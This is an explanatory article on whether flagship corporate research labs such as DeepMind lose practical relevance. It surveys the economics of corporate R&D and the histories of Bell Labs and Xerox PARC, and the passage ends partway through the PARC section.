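# Do flagship AI research labs inside large technology firms lose practical relevance? The case of DeepMind

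## What would it mean for a research lab to lose practical relevance?

A flagship research lab is a research group inside a large firm that is known for its publications or breakthroughs and has some freedom to choose its own problems. Examples include Bell Labs, at the telephone company AT&T, and IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. A prominent example in artificial intelligence is DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014.

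Firms have argued for decades about whether their research labs are worth the cost. *Industrial R&D in transition* (Anderson and Butler, 2009), which drew on interviews with more than 130 people at 15 American high-technology companies, traced the doubts to the 1980s, when competition grew and research no longer seemed to return enough to justify its cost. The usual complaint is that a lab becomes less relevant in practice as it ages, because the people who build its owner's products find less and less to use even as the lab keeps publishing papers and winning prizes. Whether that is true of DeepMind depends a good deal on what one counts as use.

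### How a lab differs from a product group

A product group builds and ships a product such as search, cloud computing or phones, and is responsible for its revenue. The clearest difference between a product group and a lab is who funds them. The handbook chapter *Corporate Research Laboratory and Corporate Business Development Group* describes a traditional arrangement in which a corporate "tax" funded the lab, which stayed fairly independent of the business units and could pursue high-risk technologies. In the late 1990s, most companies raised the share of lab funding tied to the business units' needs from 30–50 percent to as much as 70–80 percent.

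Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a modern version of the tax. *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, part of Alphabet's annual report for 2025, lists separate operating profits for Google Services (Search, YouTube, Android and the like) and Google Cloud. Alphabet charges neither of them for certain shared AI research, including the pay and computing that go into developing its general AI models. Those costs fall under "Alphabet-level activities", which lost $16.8 billion in 2025. This category, formerly called "Corporate Costs, Unallocated" according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, also includes philanthropy, some fines and part of the finance, personnel and legal budget, so the loss does not measure the lab's cost. When a product group adopts one of these models, it therefore shows that it finds the model usable, but not that it would have paid to develop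 it.

Flagship labs and business segments also work on different time horizons. Alphabet's chief executive judges the segments mainly by comparing their results with an annual plan. A flagship lab can do long-horizon research, which no current product needs and which may become useful only after several years, if ever. At General Electric, research was once extremely isolated from the business divisions. A researcher who joined in the 1960s told Anderson and Butler that his first manager spent 30 years at the company without visiting one.

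Google Research's *We're driven by unrelenting curiosities*, a statement of philosophy from around 2018, sets a different measure of success for each type of work. Basic research is judged by scientific benchmarks, work on an existing product by that product's metrics, and shared infrastructure by the number of teams that adopt it. Attempts at new products are judged first by demos and pilots, and in the long run by profit or scale of use. In practice the types overlap. People who make deep contributions to a Google product may call themselves researchers or engineers, and may or may not report to the product team.

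Technology transfer is the passage of a research result into a working product, including the engineering and the people it takes. It often fails. A manager at Kodak recalled that when he arrived in 1982, the research labs had no link with the commercial side and inventions went "over the wall". *Managing Research, Development, and Innovation*, a textbook, describes a 1979 study by Cohen and colleagues of 18 IBM projects, some successful and some not. Of the factors it lists, the most important is whether the research staff fully understand the main technology. Because transfer can fail even when the research is sound, a low count of products can't show whether a lab's results were useless or just never made it through transfer.

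### DeepMind in brief

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to work out intelligence first and then apply it to every other problem, he told Fortune in *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He sold it to Google four years later for about $500 million and turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg's company, now called Meta. He said he chose Google mainly because its computing power would speed up the research. The lab became famous for AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go in 2016, and then for AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a Nobel Prize.

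In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group that had started inside Google in 2011 and worked closer to its products. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini, which is both Google's family of general AI models and the assistant app that runs on them. In August 2026 Hassabis became the unit's chair and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over running it. The name "DeepMind" can therefore refer to the London lab before the merger or the larger unit since. Comparisons between the two have to allow for the merger, because some of what looks like a newly useful DeepMind is the staff and projects that came from Google Brain.

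### Five kinds of relevance

A lab's practical relevance is how much its work changes what its owner, or anyone else, ships or uses. It doesn't include citations, prizes or press coverage. Everyday use of the word "relevance" combines at least five things that an observer can look for separately.

- The owner's products may use the lab's work. With access to a firm's records, a researcher can count this. Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) had such access at a global technology company they call StarCo, whose database covers more than 60,000 inventions over 30 years. It identifies the research unit behind each invention and, where StarCo applied for a patent, whether the invention went into a commercial product. Outsiders have nothing like it for DeepMind and must work from announcements, papers and accounts.
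- The lab may control the owner's product decisions, such as what ships and when. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff in August 2026 that Kavukcuoglu would oversee the Gemini app and the developer teams as well as the models and frontier research.
- Outsiders may use the work. Hassabis told Fortune that more than 3 million researchers use AlphaFold, whose database of protein structures is free to everyone.
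- Rivals may use it. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, came out of a research paper that Google published in 2017. As Bloomberg Law's *Google DeepMind Shifts From Research Lab to AI Product Factory* (2024) recounts, OpenAI and Google launched products based on it within a day of each other in May 2024. Economists call such a benefit to firms that did not pay for the research a spillover. (The transformer was the work of Google's own researchers, not of DeepMind.)
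- Other scientists may build on it. Citations, prizes and borrowed methods are the signs of scientific influence. This is the one item on the list that is not practical relevance, though it can lead there years later.

A lab can gain control of a product while losing its say over what to research. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes the reorganisation that gave Kavukcuoglu charge of the Gemini app as a "further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy", with some teams moving out of the unit and into corporate Google.

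Bell Labs shows that a lab can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. One of its managers told Anderson and Butler that the laboratory had a "tremendous reputation" although its research had a relatively minor effect on AT&T's business. This is one person's recollection, and it fits the physical sciences better than the whole laboratory, which invented the transistor. In 1996 AT&T spun the laboratory off as part of Lucent Technologies, which manufactured devices, and the manager recalled that "all of a sudden" everything the researchers did bore on the company's business. The research had not changed, so a lab's relevance to its owner depends partly on who owns it and can rise or fall without the lab doing anything differently.

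### Decay, absorption or a cycle

If labs do change with age, they might do so in at least three ways, and the evidence can separate them.

The most pessimistic interpretation is decay, in which the firm uses the lab's results less and less. General Electric's central laboratory shows how this can happen. From 1946 the company charged each business unit for the laboratory and gave its director most of the budget without conditions. Much of the research turned out to be irrelevant to the units, and by 1986 many of them questioned why they needed a central laboratory. Decay means a fall from an earlier level, so a lab whose owner never used much of its work has not decayed. A few years in which the firm uses little of the lab's work do not establish decay either, because long-term research takes a long time to produce useful results, if it ever does. The decay hypothesis would be doubtful if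 a lab put as many results into products in its second decade as in its first without becoming a different kind of organisation.

Absorption is the hypothesis that the lab becomes useful by turning into a product organisation. One of Anderson and Butler's interviewees said that central research groups "got absorbed into the organizations who actually used their research" and became more oriented towards applications. At Google, product teams have also moved the other way, into the lab. 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌*, a Chinese news article from December 2026, lists what Google DeepMind had released in the preceding weeks: new Gemini models, a hosting service for AI agents, a command-line tool for programmers, speech software and a video editor. These releases fit absorption, but they don't show how much long-horizon research the lab does. The hypothesis would be wrong if Google's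 products used more and more of the lab's results while its researchers kept choosing long-horizon problems for themselves, because the lab would have become useful without turning into a product organisation. It would also be wrong if the lab reorganised itself around products and Google's use of its work did not rise.

Firms may instead move in a cycle, giving their labs freedom and taking it back as competition changes. At General Electric, Walter Robb, who took over the laboratory in 1986, reserved corporate money for overheads and made researchers get all their project funding from the business units. Projects became smaller and shorter. By 2003 a new chief executive had decided that the company did too much short-term work, and the business units' share of the funding had fallen to 50 or 60 percent. Google Research made a similar move towards freedom around 2018, when it added a substantial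 amount of long-term work "driven more by scientific curiosity than current product needs". The American Institute of Physics' *HOPI Final report*, the full report of Anderson and Butler's study, concludes that industry may never agree on how to conduct its research, which gives some reason to expect more such swings.

Control that stayed tight after competition eased would count against a cycle, as would swings in control that had little to do with competition. General Electric fits a cycle poorly on the second count, because Robb's reform came when profits were rising and its partial reversal followed a change of chief executive. DeepMind's history shows a long move towards control and, so far, no move back. That pattern is consistent with both absorption and the first half of a cycle, and distinguishing them will require more time or evidence from older firms.

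### Headlines, prizes and rankings

Much of the public argument about DeepMind rests on evidence that cannot distinguish between these hypotheses, and headlines are the weakest of that evidence. In February 2026, Fortune credited Hassabis with making OpenAI declare a "code red". Six months later, in the same magazine, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described the same unit as falling apart. A lab's usefulness to its owner seldom reverses in half a year, but its latest model's standing against rivals easily can, and press coverage tends to follow the model. Other headlines hardly change. Bloomberg Law described the lab as turning into an "AI product factory" in June 2024, and 凤凰网科技 used the same phrase in Chinese in December 2026. The change may have taken two and a half years, or the phrase may fit any month with enough product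 launches.

Prizes are more reliable, but they don't measure practical relevance. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. The award is strong evidence of scientific influence, but it doesn't show that anyone working on Search or Android used the result. Prizes also come years after the work, so a lab can keep winning them long after its practical relevance has changed in either direction.

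Benchmark ranks have the opposite fault, since they are current but do not last. In Google's *Q4 earnings call* for 2025, Pichai claimed the lead on the text, vision and image-to-video leaderboards of LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. But according to The Business Times, Gemini had overtaken its competitors only briefly, in November 2025. By August 2026, Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months after it trailed rivals in internal tests in areas such as coding. Ranks also don't measure what people do with a model. User counts are a closer measure of practical relevance, and the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026. That figure is Google's own, though, and some of those users must come through the company's other products, which the lab did not build.

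## Why do firms pay for research that their product groups did not ask for?

American businesses spent $337 billion on research and development in 2018, but only about a fifth of it went to research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Development creates or improves products the firm means to sell. Research is harder to justify to shareholders, because the firm often can't predict what a result will be good for or stop other firms from using it. Economists have proposed several reasons to pay for it anyway. Some apply only if the firm uses the results itself, while others apply even if no product group uses them.

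### Results that nobody can own

In 1959 Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, published *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, which explained why private firms do less basic research than society would want. A basic result is usually a fact or a theory, and much of its value comes from the later research it makes possible, often in another industry. A firm can rarely patent such a result, so it pays the whole cost of the research but gets only part of the benefit, while the rest goes to others as a spillover.

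The argument also implies that firms with many kinds of product are more likely to do basic research, because nobody knows where a result will be useful and these firms are more likely to have a product it improves. Nylon, for example, came from DuPont chemists who were studying polymers and noticed that they could draw filaments from the molten material. DuPont already had operations in textiles, cars and military supplies, all of which came to use nylon. Google is similarly broad, with a search engine, video site, phones and cloud business.

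Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2013), in *Back to Basics*, tested the prediction on French firms between 2000 and 2006 and found that those active in more industries spent more on basic research relative to applied research, even after controlling for firm size. Causation could run the other way, since good basic research may lead a firm into new industries. Using a model fitted to the data, the economists also estimated that firms fail to capture 89 percent of the spillovers from basic research across industries, so operating in several industries seems to help a firm capture only a small part of them.

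*Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (Rosenberg, 2009), an essay first published in 1990, starts from the same gap between private and social returns and asks why firms pay for any basic research at all. AcaWiki's summary of the essay lists several answers. Established firms can wait a long time for a payoff. Some buyers, such as a government that is the only customer in its market, treat basic research as a sign of competence. Researchers' motives may differ from their employer's. Some basic discoveries were accidents, made by people working on an applied problem. Rosenberg also suggests that taking part in a research community may be the best way for a firm to keep up with it. Unlike accidental discovery, this can explain why a firm would set up or buy a lab to do basic research, as Google did with DeepMind.

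### Learning from other people's research

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) developed that idea into a theory in *Absorptive Capacity*. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. It depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related subjects, which the firm learns partly by doing research itself. A company whose staff have trained large AI models can tell sooner which new papers matter, and can reproduce a method without waiting for someone to sell it.

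On this view, a lab can be worth funding even if its owner uses none of its inventions. If only firms with their own researchers can use what others discover, then firms have more reason to employ researchers when more knowledge is in circulation. Spillovers may therefore raise spending on research instead of lowering it.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that firms responded little or not at all to advances in abstract public knowledge, although people trained at universities did increase innovation inside firms. If outside knowledge reaches firms mostly through people who have it, a firm could get much of the benefit by hiring them, and its lab matters partly because it attracts them.

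### Scientists who accept less pay

A lab that lets its staff publish may be able to hire them for less pay. This is difficult to measure because the most able scientists tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom, which hides any pay they give up for that freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) held ability constant by comparing offers made to the same person, using postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. In the working-paper version, Stern estimated that firms that let employees publish paid 25 percent less on average. The result held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing each person's own offers.

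Stern separated two reasons why a firm might allow publishing. Scientists may like doing and publishing their own research enough to accept lower pay. Publishing may also be a "ticket of admission" that gives the firm earlier access to discoveries it can sell, and the firm may share those gains with its scientists through higher pay. The pay discount he measured is the net result of these two opposing effects.

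Scientists also differ widely around this average. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing without extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly for advancing knowledge wanted more compensation for giving it up than those who valued it for their careers, and more able scientists also wanted more. A flagship lab that recruits at the top of the field therefore has more to gain from letting its researchers publish than an ordinary lab does. All of this evidence comes from biology, and AI researchers may value publishing differently. They may also accept less money in return for other things, such as the computing power that drew Hassabis to Google.

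A lab's reputation also attracts researchers who have not yet applied. Papers and prizes show them that the lab does serious work and lets its staff take credit for it. The firm may then gain from a famous result it never uses, if the people it attracts eventually produce something the firm can use.

### Research as an option

A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. Similarly, a firm can pay a modest sum for research to find out whether an idea works, and only then decide whether to build a product.

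Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product would cost $5 billion to build and would be worth $25 billion if a certain scientific idea turned out to be right, but nothing otherwise. The idea has a 4 percent chance of being right. If the firm builds the product straight away, it spends $5 billion to get back $1 billion on average. If it first spends $500 million on research that settles the question, it can build the product only if the idea is right. It then has a 4 percent chance of gaining $20 billion, which is worth $800 million on average, more than the $500 million the research costs.

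The most the firm can lose in this second case is the cost of the research, so a riskier project can be worth more. If the chance of success fell to 2 percent but the product would be worth $50 billion, its average value would still be $1 billion, but the value of the option would rise to $900 million. This gives a rich company a reason to fund projects that will probably fail and that a product group would reject.

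However, the calculation requires a probability, and Nelson came to doubt that anyone has one. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he wrote that the people involved in a technical advance often did not even imagine the path it would take, let alone know the odds. This uncertainty supports continuing some unplanned research. But it doesn't show how much to spend, and it makes the option argument hard to refute, because defenders of a lab that has produced nothing useful can always answer that the payoff is still to come.

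### The case against

When a firm publishes its research, its competitors can use the results. DuPont loses nothing if a hospital uses one of its discoveries, but a rival chemical company can use the same discovery to take DuPont's customers. Xerox's research centre PARC is usually cited as a warning, because Apple, Microsoft and others profited from ideas that Xerox failed to sell.

A product group also knows things about customers that a lab doesn't, such as which faults annoy them and what they would pay to have fixed. A lab cut off from such practical problems may lose a source of good research questions as well as a market for its results. In 1959 Nelson assumed that basic research goes on with little awareness of practical uses, but studying the history of the transistor persuaded him that many scientists do basic research with a practical puzzle in mind. Surveys of industrial research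 executives later showed that the academic fields most useful to them were mostly organised around practical problems. However, product groups know best what their present customers want, which is a poor guide to products that nobody sells yet.

Research managers may also pursue fame at the owner's expense. Executives usually know less about a research field than the people they fund, so they can't easily tell a promising long shot from a project that will mainly produce a celebrated paper. The researchers' next jobs may depend more on the paper than on the long shot. If publishing is part of a scientist's compensation, as Stern's result suggests, the scientist has a further reason to choose work that will publish well. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) mentions a related conflict between researchers' need for speculative long-term projects and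 a company culture that rewards directly commercial work.

Their main argument, though, is that a large firm can buy inventions instead of making them. In their model, universities at first help corporate labs by training scientists for them. Later, university research also feeds start-ups, and large firms come to prefer working with these start-ups or buying them over running a lab. Evidence from the 1920s and 1930s supports the idea that outside supply matters. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that firms turned to science when their inventions relied on fields in which American universities lagged behind, especially if the firms were large and had few competitors. DeepMind doesn't fit neatly into either option, since Google bought it as a start-up and then kept it as a lab.

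### Own use against rivals' use

The arguments for and against a corporate lab both depend on who uses its results. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, measured this for American companies between 1980 and 2015. They searched about 1.3 million patents for citations to about 800,000 scientific articles with at least one author at a listed company. When a company's patent cited the company's own article, they counted it as own use. They weighted citations from other companies' patents by how much the two companies' product markets overlapped, so that use by close competitors counted most.

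Corporate patents in the sample cited only about 70,000 of the articles, leaving most of them uncited. Of the 2,781 companies that published, just 734 cited one of their own articles in a patent. Patent citations are an imperfect measure, but they were consistent with a 1994 survey of laboratory directors. Arora and colleagues found that companies whose patents cited more corporate science also reported in the survey that other firms' research had contributed more to their projects.

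The economists then found that a company's stock-market value was higher, relative to its assets, when its own patents cited its science, and lower when rivals' patents did. A promising field attracts a company and its rivals at the same time, which can hide the harm that rivals do. The economists therefore used differences in state tax credits for R&D, which change how much rivals patent but not how promising the science is. They estimated that about two citations from a company's own patents offset the loss in value from three citations by rivals.

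Spending on science followed the same pattern. Companies published more after their own patents cited their research and less after rivals' patents cited it. Only citations to articles from the previous five years, and citations from a company's better patents, were associated with more publishing. This is consistent with managers continuing to fund research that their own engineers have recently used. It also means a lab can't rely on old successes indefinitely to keep its funding.

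These results also bear on the recruiting argument. If companies published mainly to impress scientists, customers or regulators, citations by rivals should help them, because they confirm that the work is good. But such citations were associated with lower value, which suggests that, for the average company, the loss to competitors outweighs the gain in reputation. The results give more support to the absorptive capacity argument. Companies with more publications produced more patents for a given amount of R&D, even after the economists accounted for patents that cited the company's own articles. So research may help a company choose what to work on even when its results don't appear in the invention.

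A company can't easily keep the research it uses and drop the research that benefits other companies, because the two overlap. Articles cited by a company's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies, compared with 0.1 for the rest. In 1990, companies used their own research as often as rivals did, but by 2015 rivals used it twice as often, according to the American Economic Association. Over the whole period, the number of corporate articles fell by about 60 percent relative to sales. Arora and colleagues roughly estimated that changes in who used the science accounted for up to 40 percent of the fall in publications.

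The economists don't claim to have proved cause and effect, and the tax credits help only with the estimate for rivals. Their results may not apply to Google, because the sample includes only manufacturing companies and ends in 2015, just after Google bought DeepMind. Software companies can also adopt a published method without patenting anything, so patent citations probably miss much of the use that owners and rivals make of AI research. Even in theory, a gain for rivals doesn't always reduce research. If a rival's progress forces a company to improve its products faster, research that speeds up the improvement becomes more valuable.

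### When is a lab worth its cost?

A simple example shows how these forces combine. All of its numbers are invented, and it reuses the $20 billion success from the option above. A lab costs $500 million a year, of which $300 million is pay and $200 million is computing. Each year its work has a 4 percent chance of producing the success and otherwise produces nothing. Rivals take some share of the value. The owner's average gain per year is

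chance of success × value × (1 − rivals' share) − cost of the lab.

| Case | Rivals' share | Cost of the lab | Average value to the owner | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | $500 million | $600 million | +$100 million |
| Rivals take more | 50% | $500 million | $400 million | −$100 million |
| Computing costs double | 25% | $700 million | $600 million | −$100 million |

The lab breaks even when rivals take 37.5 percent of the value, or when they take 25 percent and computing costs $300 million. The science is equally good in all three rows, so a lab can become a bad investment just because competitors copy faster or experiments become more expensive.

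When rivals take half the value of a lab's research, the owner can keep more of it by banning publication, but researchers who value publishing will then want higher pay. If a ban cut the rivals' share to 25 percent, the owner's average value would rise from $400 million to $600 million. But if the researchers had been accepting 25 percent less pay in return for the right to publish, keeping them would now cost $400 million instead of $300 million. Half of the gain from secrecy would go to salaries, and the lab would just break even. Publication rules at a lab like DeepMind involve the same trade-off.

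The decision is also very sensitive to the lab's yearly chance of success, which nobody knows. If rivals take half the value, a 4 percent chance means an expected loss of $100 million a year, while a 6 percent chance means an expected gain of the same size. An executive can't tell 4 percent from 6. Even ten years without a success would be weak evidence against the lab, because a lab with a 4 percent chance each year has about a two-in-three chance of producing nothing in that time.

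The example leaves out smaller, steadier benefits, such as helping product groups use outside research. If these were worth $100 million a year, they would cover the loss in either of the losing cases. A firm's view of its lab may therefore depend on services that get no publicity.

### Who should pay for the lab

Nelson's spillover problem can also arise inside one company, because a lab that is worth its cost to the firm may not be worth it to any single product group. Suppose four groups would share the $600 million in the first row equally. Each would gain $150 million on average, so none would pay the lab's $500 million cost alone, and each would prefer to let the other three pay.

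Funding from headquarters, which Alphabet uses for its shared AI research, solves this problem. Headquarters can also wait longer for a payoff than a product group can. But when a product group isn't paying for a project, it has less reason to say what it needs or to push for an end to work that is going nowhere, and the lab's managers have more room to follow their own interests.

A lab funded by product groups learns what they want faster than a centrally funded one, but it neglects work that would help several groups a little or a future product a lot. Many firms therefore combine the two kinds of funding, so that headquarters pays for staff and long-term research and product groups pay for specific projects. General Electric had returned to such a mixture by 2003. The right mixture depends on how many groups could use the same result. This favours central funding for general AI models,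 which can be used in search, phones and cloud services, and product-group funding for features that only one group needs.

Where in a firm research takes place also seems to affect what it produces. Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared firms with central research organisations and firms that spread research among their divisions. They expected central research to draw on a wider range of technologies, because it makes coordination between units easier, and to have a larger and broader effect on later technology. According to Yang and colleagues, the study found that centralised firms search more broadly and have broader impact. Yang and colleagues also cite other work which found that such firms get more patents per dollar of R&D.

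These comparisons don't establish that centralising research would make a given firm's work more influential. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) point out that the earlier studies compared firms at one time, and that firms may choose a central lab because their research is ambitious. They then studied changes in how firms organised research and found that links between inventors were part of the explanation. According to Yang and colleagues, centralised firms have better-connected researchers, who can take in and combine knowledge from different parts of the company.

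Broader impact also doesn't necessarily mean greater use by the owner, since an invention influences later technology whether the owner or a competitor builds on it. Some of the impact of central research may therefore be the spillover that makes it costly. Yang and colleagues note that studies of how firms organise R&D have concentrated on research and almost ignored development. These studies give better grounds for expecting a central lab to produce influential ideas than for expecting its owner to turn them into products.

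## What became of earlier corporate research labs?

Large American companies published much less science in 2006 than in 1980, and several of their best-known labs shrank, changed owners or turned towards product work. Decline therefore seems normal for corporate labs, but a company can publish less for reasons that have little to do with how useful its lab is.

### Fewer papers and more patents

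*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) covers more than 4,000 listed American companies that spent money on R&D and had at least one patent between 1980 and 2006. The economists searched science and engineering journals and conference proceedings and found 452,297 articles with at least one author at these companies. Just over half of the companies published at least one article.

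Among those that did, the average number of papers a year fell by about 60 percent over the period, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Part of the fall in papers came from new companies that did little research. When the economists compared each company only with itself over time, the fall was about 20 percent per decade. It was about 25 percent for companies that had already published in the early 1980s, which are the most like the owner of a flagship lab. These companies went from about 19 papers a year to about 14 ten years later.

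The decline was largest among the most influential papers. The number of company papers in the top quarter by citations fell by more than a third over the period, while the number in the bottom quarter held steady. Drug and energy companies published more papers overall, but they too published fewer in leading journals.

Corporate R&D spending also shifted away from research. According to National Science Foundation figures cited by Arora and colleagues, basic and applied research fell from 28 percent of corporate R&D in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009. Smaller companies meanwhile did a growing share of R&D. Companies with more than 10,000 employees accounted for 73 percent of R&D not funded by the federal government in 1985, but 51 percent in 2008.

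*Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study with a smaller sample, found that companies published less in journals of basic research but not in applied ones. If companies had been doing as much research as before and just keeping more of it secret, they should have held back mainly applied results, which are the most useful to a competitor.

Acquisition prices offer another check, because a buyer that values a company's scientists should pay for them even if it plans to stop them publishing. Among the 26,884 acquisitions in the 2018 study, companies with more publications sold for more in the earlier deals, after allowing for their size and patents. In the later deals this premium had disappeared, while patents were worth as much as before. However, only 836 of the acquired companies had published anything, so the result depends on a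 small part of the sample.

In deals between 1985 and 1996, the acquired scientists' output did not fall in the three years after the sale, but in deals between 1997 and 2004, it fell by about a third of the average. These deals are the closest comparison in the data to Google's acquisition of DeepMind, but most of the acquired companies had published only a handful of papers.

### Did companies stop needing science?

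A company may cut research because it has become more expensive or because it brings in less. Arora and colleagues used share prices to tell these apart. An existing research record should be worth more if research has become more expensive, because a competitor would have to pay more to build one, and worth less if research brings in less.

Share prices were consistent with the second explanation. Among companies that had already published in the early 1980s, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of stock-market value in the first decade of the data and about $295,000 by the end of the second decade. The value associated with patents did not fall. These are correlations, and investors can misjudge research, but the prices companies paid to acquire each other changed in the same way.

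Science itself remained useful. Companies that published research cited science more often in their patents over time, and the average age of the cited articles stayed at about ten years. Companies seem to have needed science as much as before but seen less benefit in producing their own.

These citations were to all published science, regardless of who funded it, so the 2018 study did not settle whether companies' own science had become less useful to them. The later study of spillovers by Arora and colleagues partly answers that question. Between 1980 and 2015, companies' patents became more likely to cite the companies' own science, although citations by rivals grew faster. This pattern is more consistent with competitors benefiting increasingly from companies' research than with that research becoming less useful to the companies themselves.

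Companies could also get more of what they needed from outside. The 2018 study cites a survey of more than 6,000 American firms. Of those that had innovated between 2007 and 2009, 49 percent traced their most important new product to an external source. Universities had begun to license their discoveries more actively after a 1980 change in the law, and venture capital gave scientists a way to start their own companies.

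The 2015 version offers two further explanations. Companies that narrowed their range of businesses the most also cut their publications the most, which is consistent with Nelson's argument about breadth. Companies that faced more competition from Chinese imports published less and spent less on R&D, but patented more. The 2018 version discusses both explanations without testing them.

Corporate science was valuable in the 1920s and 1930s, when American universities were weaker. Arora, Belenzon and Kosenko found that companies that did research in those decades produced novel patents and had high stock-market values. If a lab's value depends on what its owner can get elsewhere, corporate labs could become more valuable again in fields where universities can't afford the equipment.

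When a company withdraws from research, others may not be able to easily replace it. Arora, Belenzon, Patacconi and Jungkyu Suh argued in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2020) that large labs had combined several disciplines on a scale that start-ups and universities could not match. Universities may produce more science as companies withdraw, but that science is often hard to turn into a product.

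### Have large companies come back?

The 2018 study ends before the recent boom in AI. *DISCERN 2.0* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) extends a related database of corporate papers and patents to 2021. The preliminary version contains about 762,000 papers from 1980 to 2015 and 217,000 from the following six years. The average rose by about 70 percent between the two periods, from roughly 21,000 papers a year to 36,000. But patents per year more than doubled, so companies published fewer papers per patent than before.

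These averages aren't adjusted for growth in the number of companies or in science as a whole. They also can't be compared with the earlier statistics, because the new database uses a broader index of publications. It contains 31 percent more papers for 1980–2015 than the old one, mostly because of the broader index but also because it matches authors to companies better. Joining the two series would show a recovery that came partly from the change of index.

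Evidence of a return is clearer in particular fields. *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia* (Shvadron, 2024), which analyses the same database, found significant increases in corporate papers on AI, quantum computing and robotics, though growth in three fields doesn't establish that companies have returned to science in general. Companies may have been responding to new commercial opportunities, or hiring academics who would have published anyway.

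The largest companies have also regained ground in invention. *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines patents that combine technological components in a new way. The share of these patents held by the 50 listed companies with the highest sales fell until about 2000 and then recovered. By 2015 it was about 23 percent, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Role of Mega Firms in Patenting and Follow-On Innovation*. After 2001, other inventors also built more on the largest companies' novel patents, relative to those of smaller companies. But a novel patent doesn't have to involve new science, so large companies could have recovered as inventors without rebuilding their labs.

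### Bell Labs

Averages can't show why a particular lab declined. At Bell Labs, the main cause was a change in its owner's market.

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. Its local telephone companies paid it a share of their revenue, part of which funded research, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, paid to develop equipment. Regulators let the telephone companies recover such costs from their customers, so telephone subscribers in effect paid for Bell Labs. No competitor could undercut AT&T by not funding a lab.

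The monopoly also gave AT&T good reasons to do long-term research. It owned the whole network and kept equipment in service for decades, so a more reliable component could save it money for many years. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 while searching for something better than the network's fragile vacuum tubes and slow mechanical switches.

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T to make it give up Western Electric. Under the consent decree that settled the case in 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of most businesses other than telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer, 2020) compares later citations to the 7,820 patents covered by the decree with citations to similar patents from other owners. The working-paper version estimates that the decree increased follow-on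 invention by 17 percent, mainly among small and young companies.

All of the increase came from outside the telephone equipment industry. Within that industry, AT&T still bought most of its equipment from Western Electric, so a newcomer with a free licence had few customers. AT&T therefore lost little by giving its patents away. The companies that benefited were mostly in markets the decree barred AT&T from entering, and they could not use its inventions to take its telephone customers.

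The lab remained productive after the decree. In 1969 its researchers invented the charge-coupled device, a light sensor that later made digital cameras possible, and began work on Unix, an operating system that spread through universities. Outsiders used the lab's results heavily for almost three decades without obvious harm to its research. This fits the statistical finding that it is use by direct competitors that discourages a company from doing research.

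The break-up of AT&T in 1984 did more damage. To settle another antitrust case, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and lost the payments they had made towards its research. Some of Bell Labs' staff moved to Bellcore, a new lab that the local companies shared. AT&T now had to compete for long-distance customers with companies such as MCI, which had no comparable lab to support.

One of its managers recalled that Bell Labs' move to Lucent in 1996 made its work more relevant to its owner, but the move also tied the lab to a single industry. When telephone companies stopped buying equipment a few years later, Lucent's revenue collapsed. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and the merged company began to withdraw from basic physics in 2008. In 2009, two former Bell Labs researchers shared a Nobel Prize for the light sensor they had invented 40 years earlier. Nokia bought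 Alcatel-Lucent in 2016.

Research at Bell Labs declined after changes in who paid for it. The decline is weak evidence about the effect of age, because the lab was almost 60 years old at AT&T's break-up and was still doing research that later won Nobel Prizes.

### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, in California in 1970. The company dominated the copier market and wanted to prepare for offices that ran on computers. Within a few years, PARC's researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and Ethernet, a way to connect computers in a building.

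Xerox made a lot of money from another of the lab's inventions, the laser printer. The engineer Gary Starkweather began working on it at an older Xerox lab in New York State, where his managers discouraged it, and moved to PARC in 1971. Xerox began selling the 9700, a large laser printer, in 1977. Laser printing became a business worth billions of dollars, and histories of PARC often credit it with repaying the lab's cost many times over.

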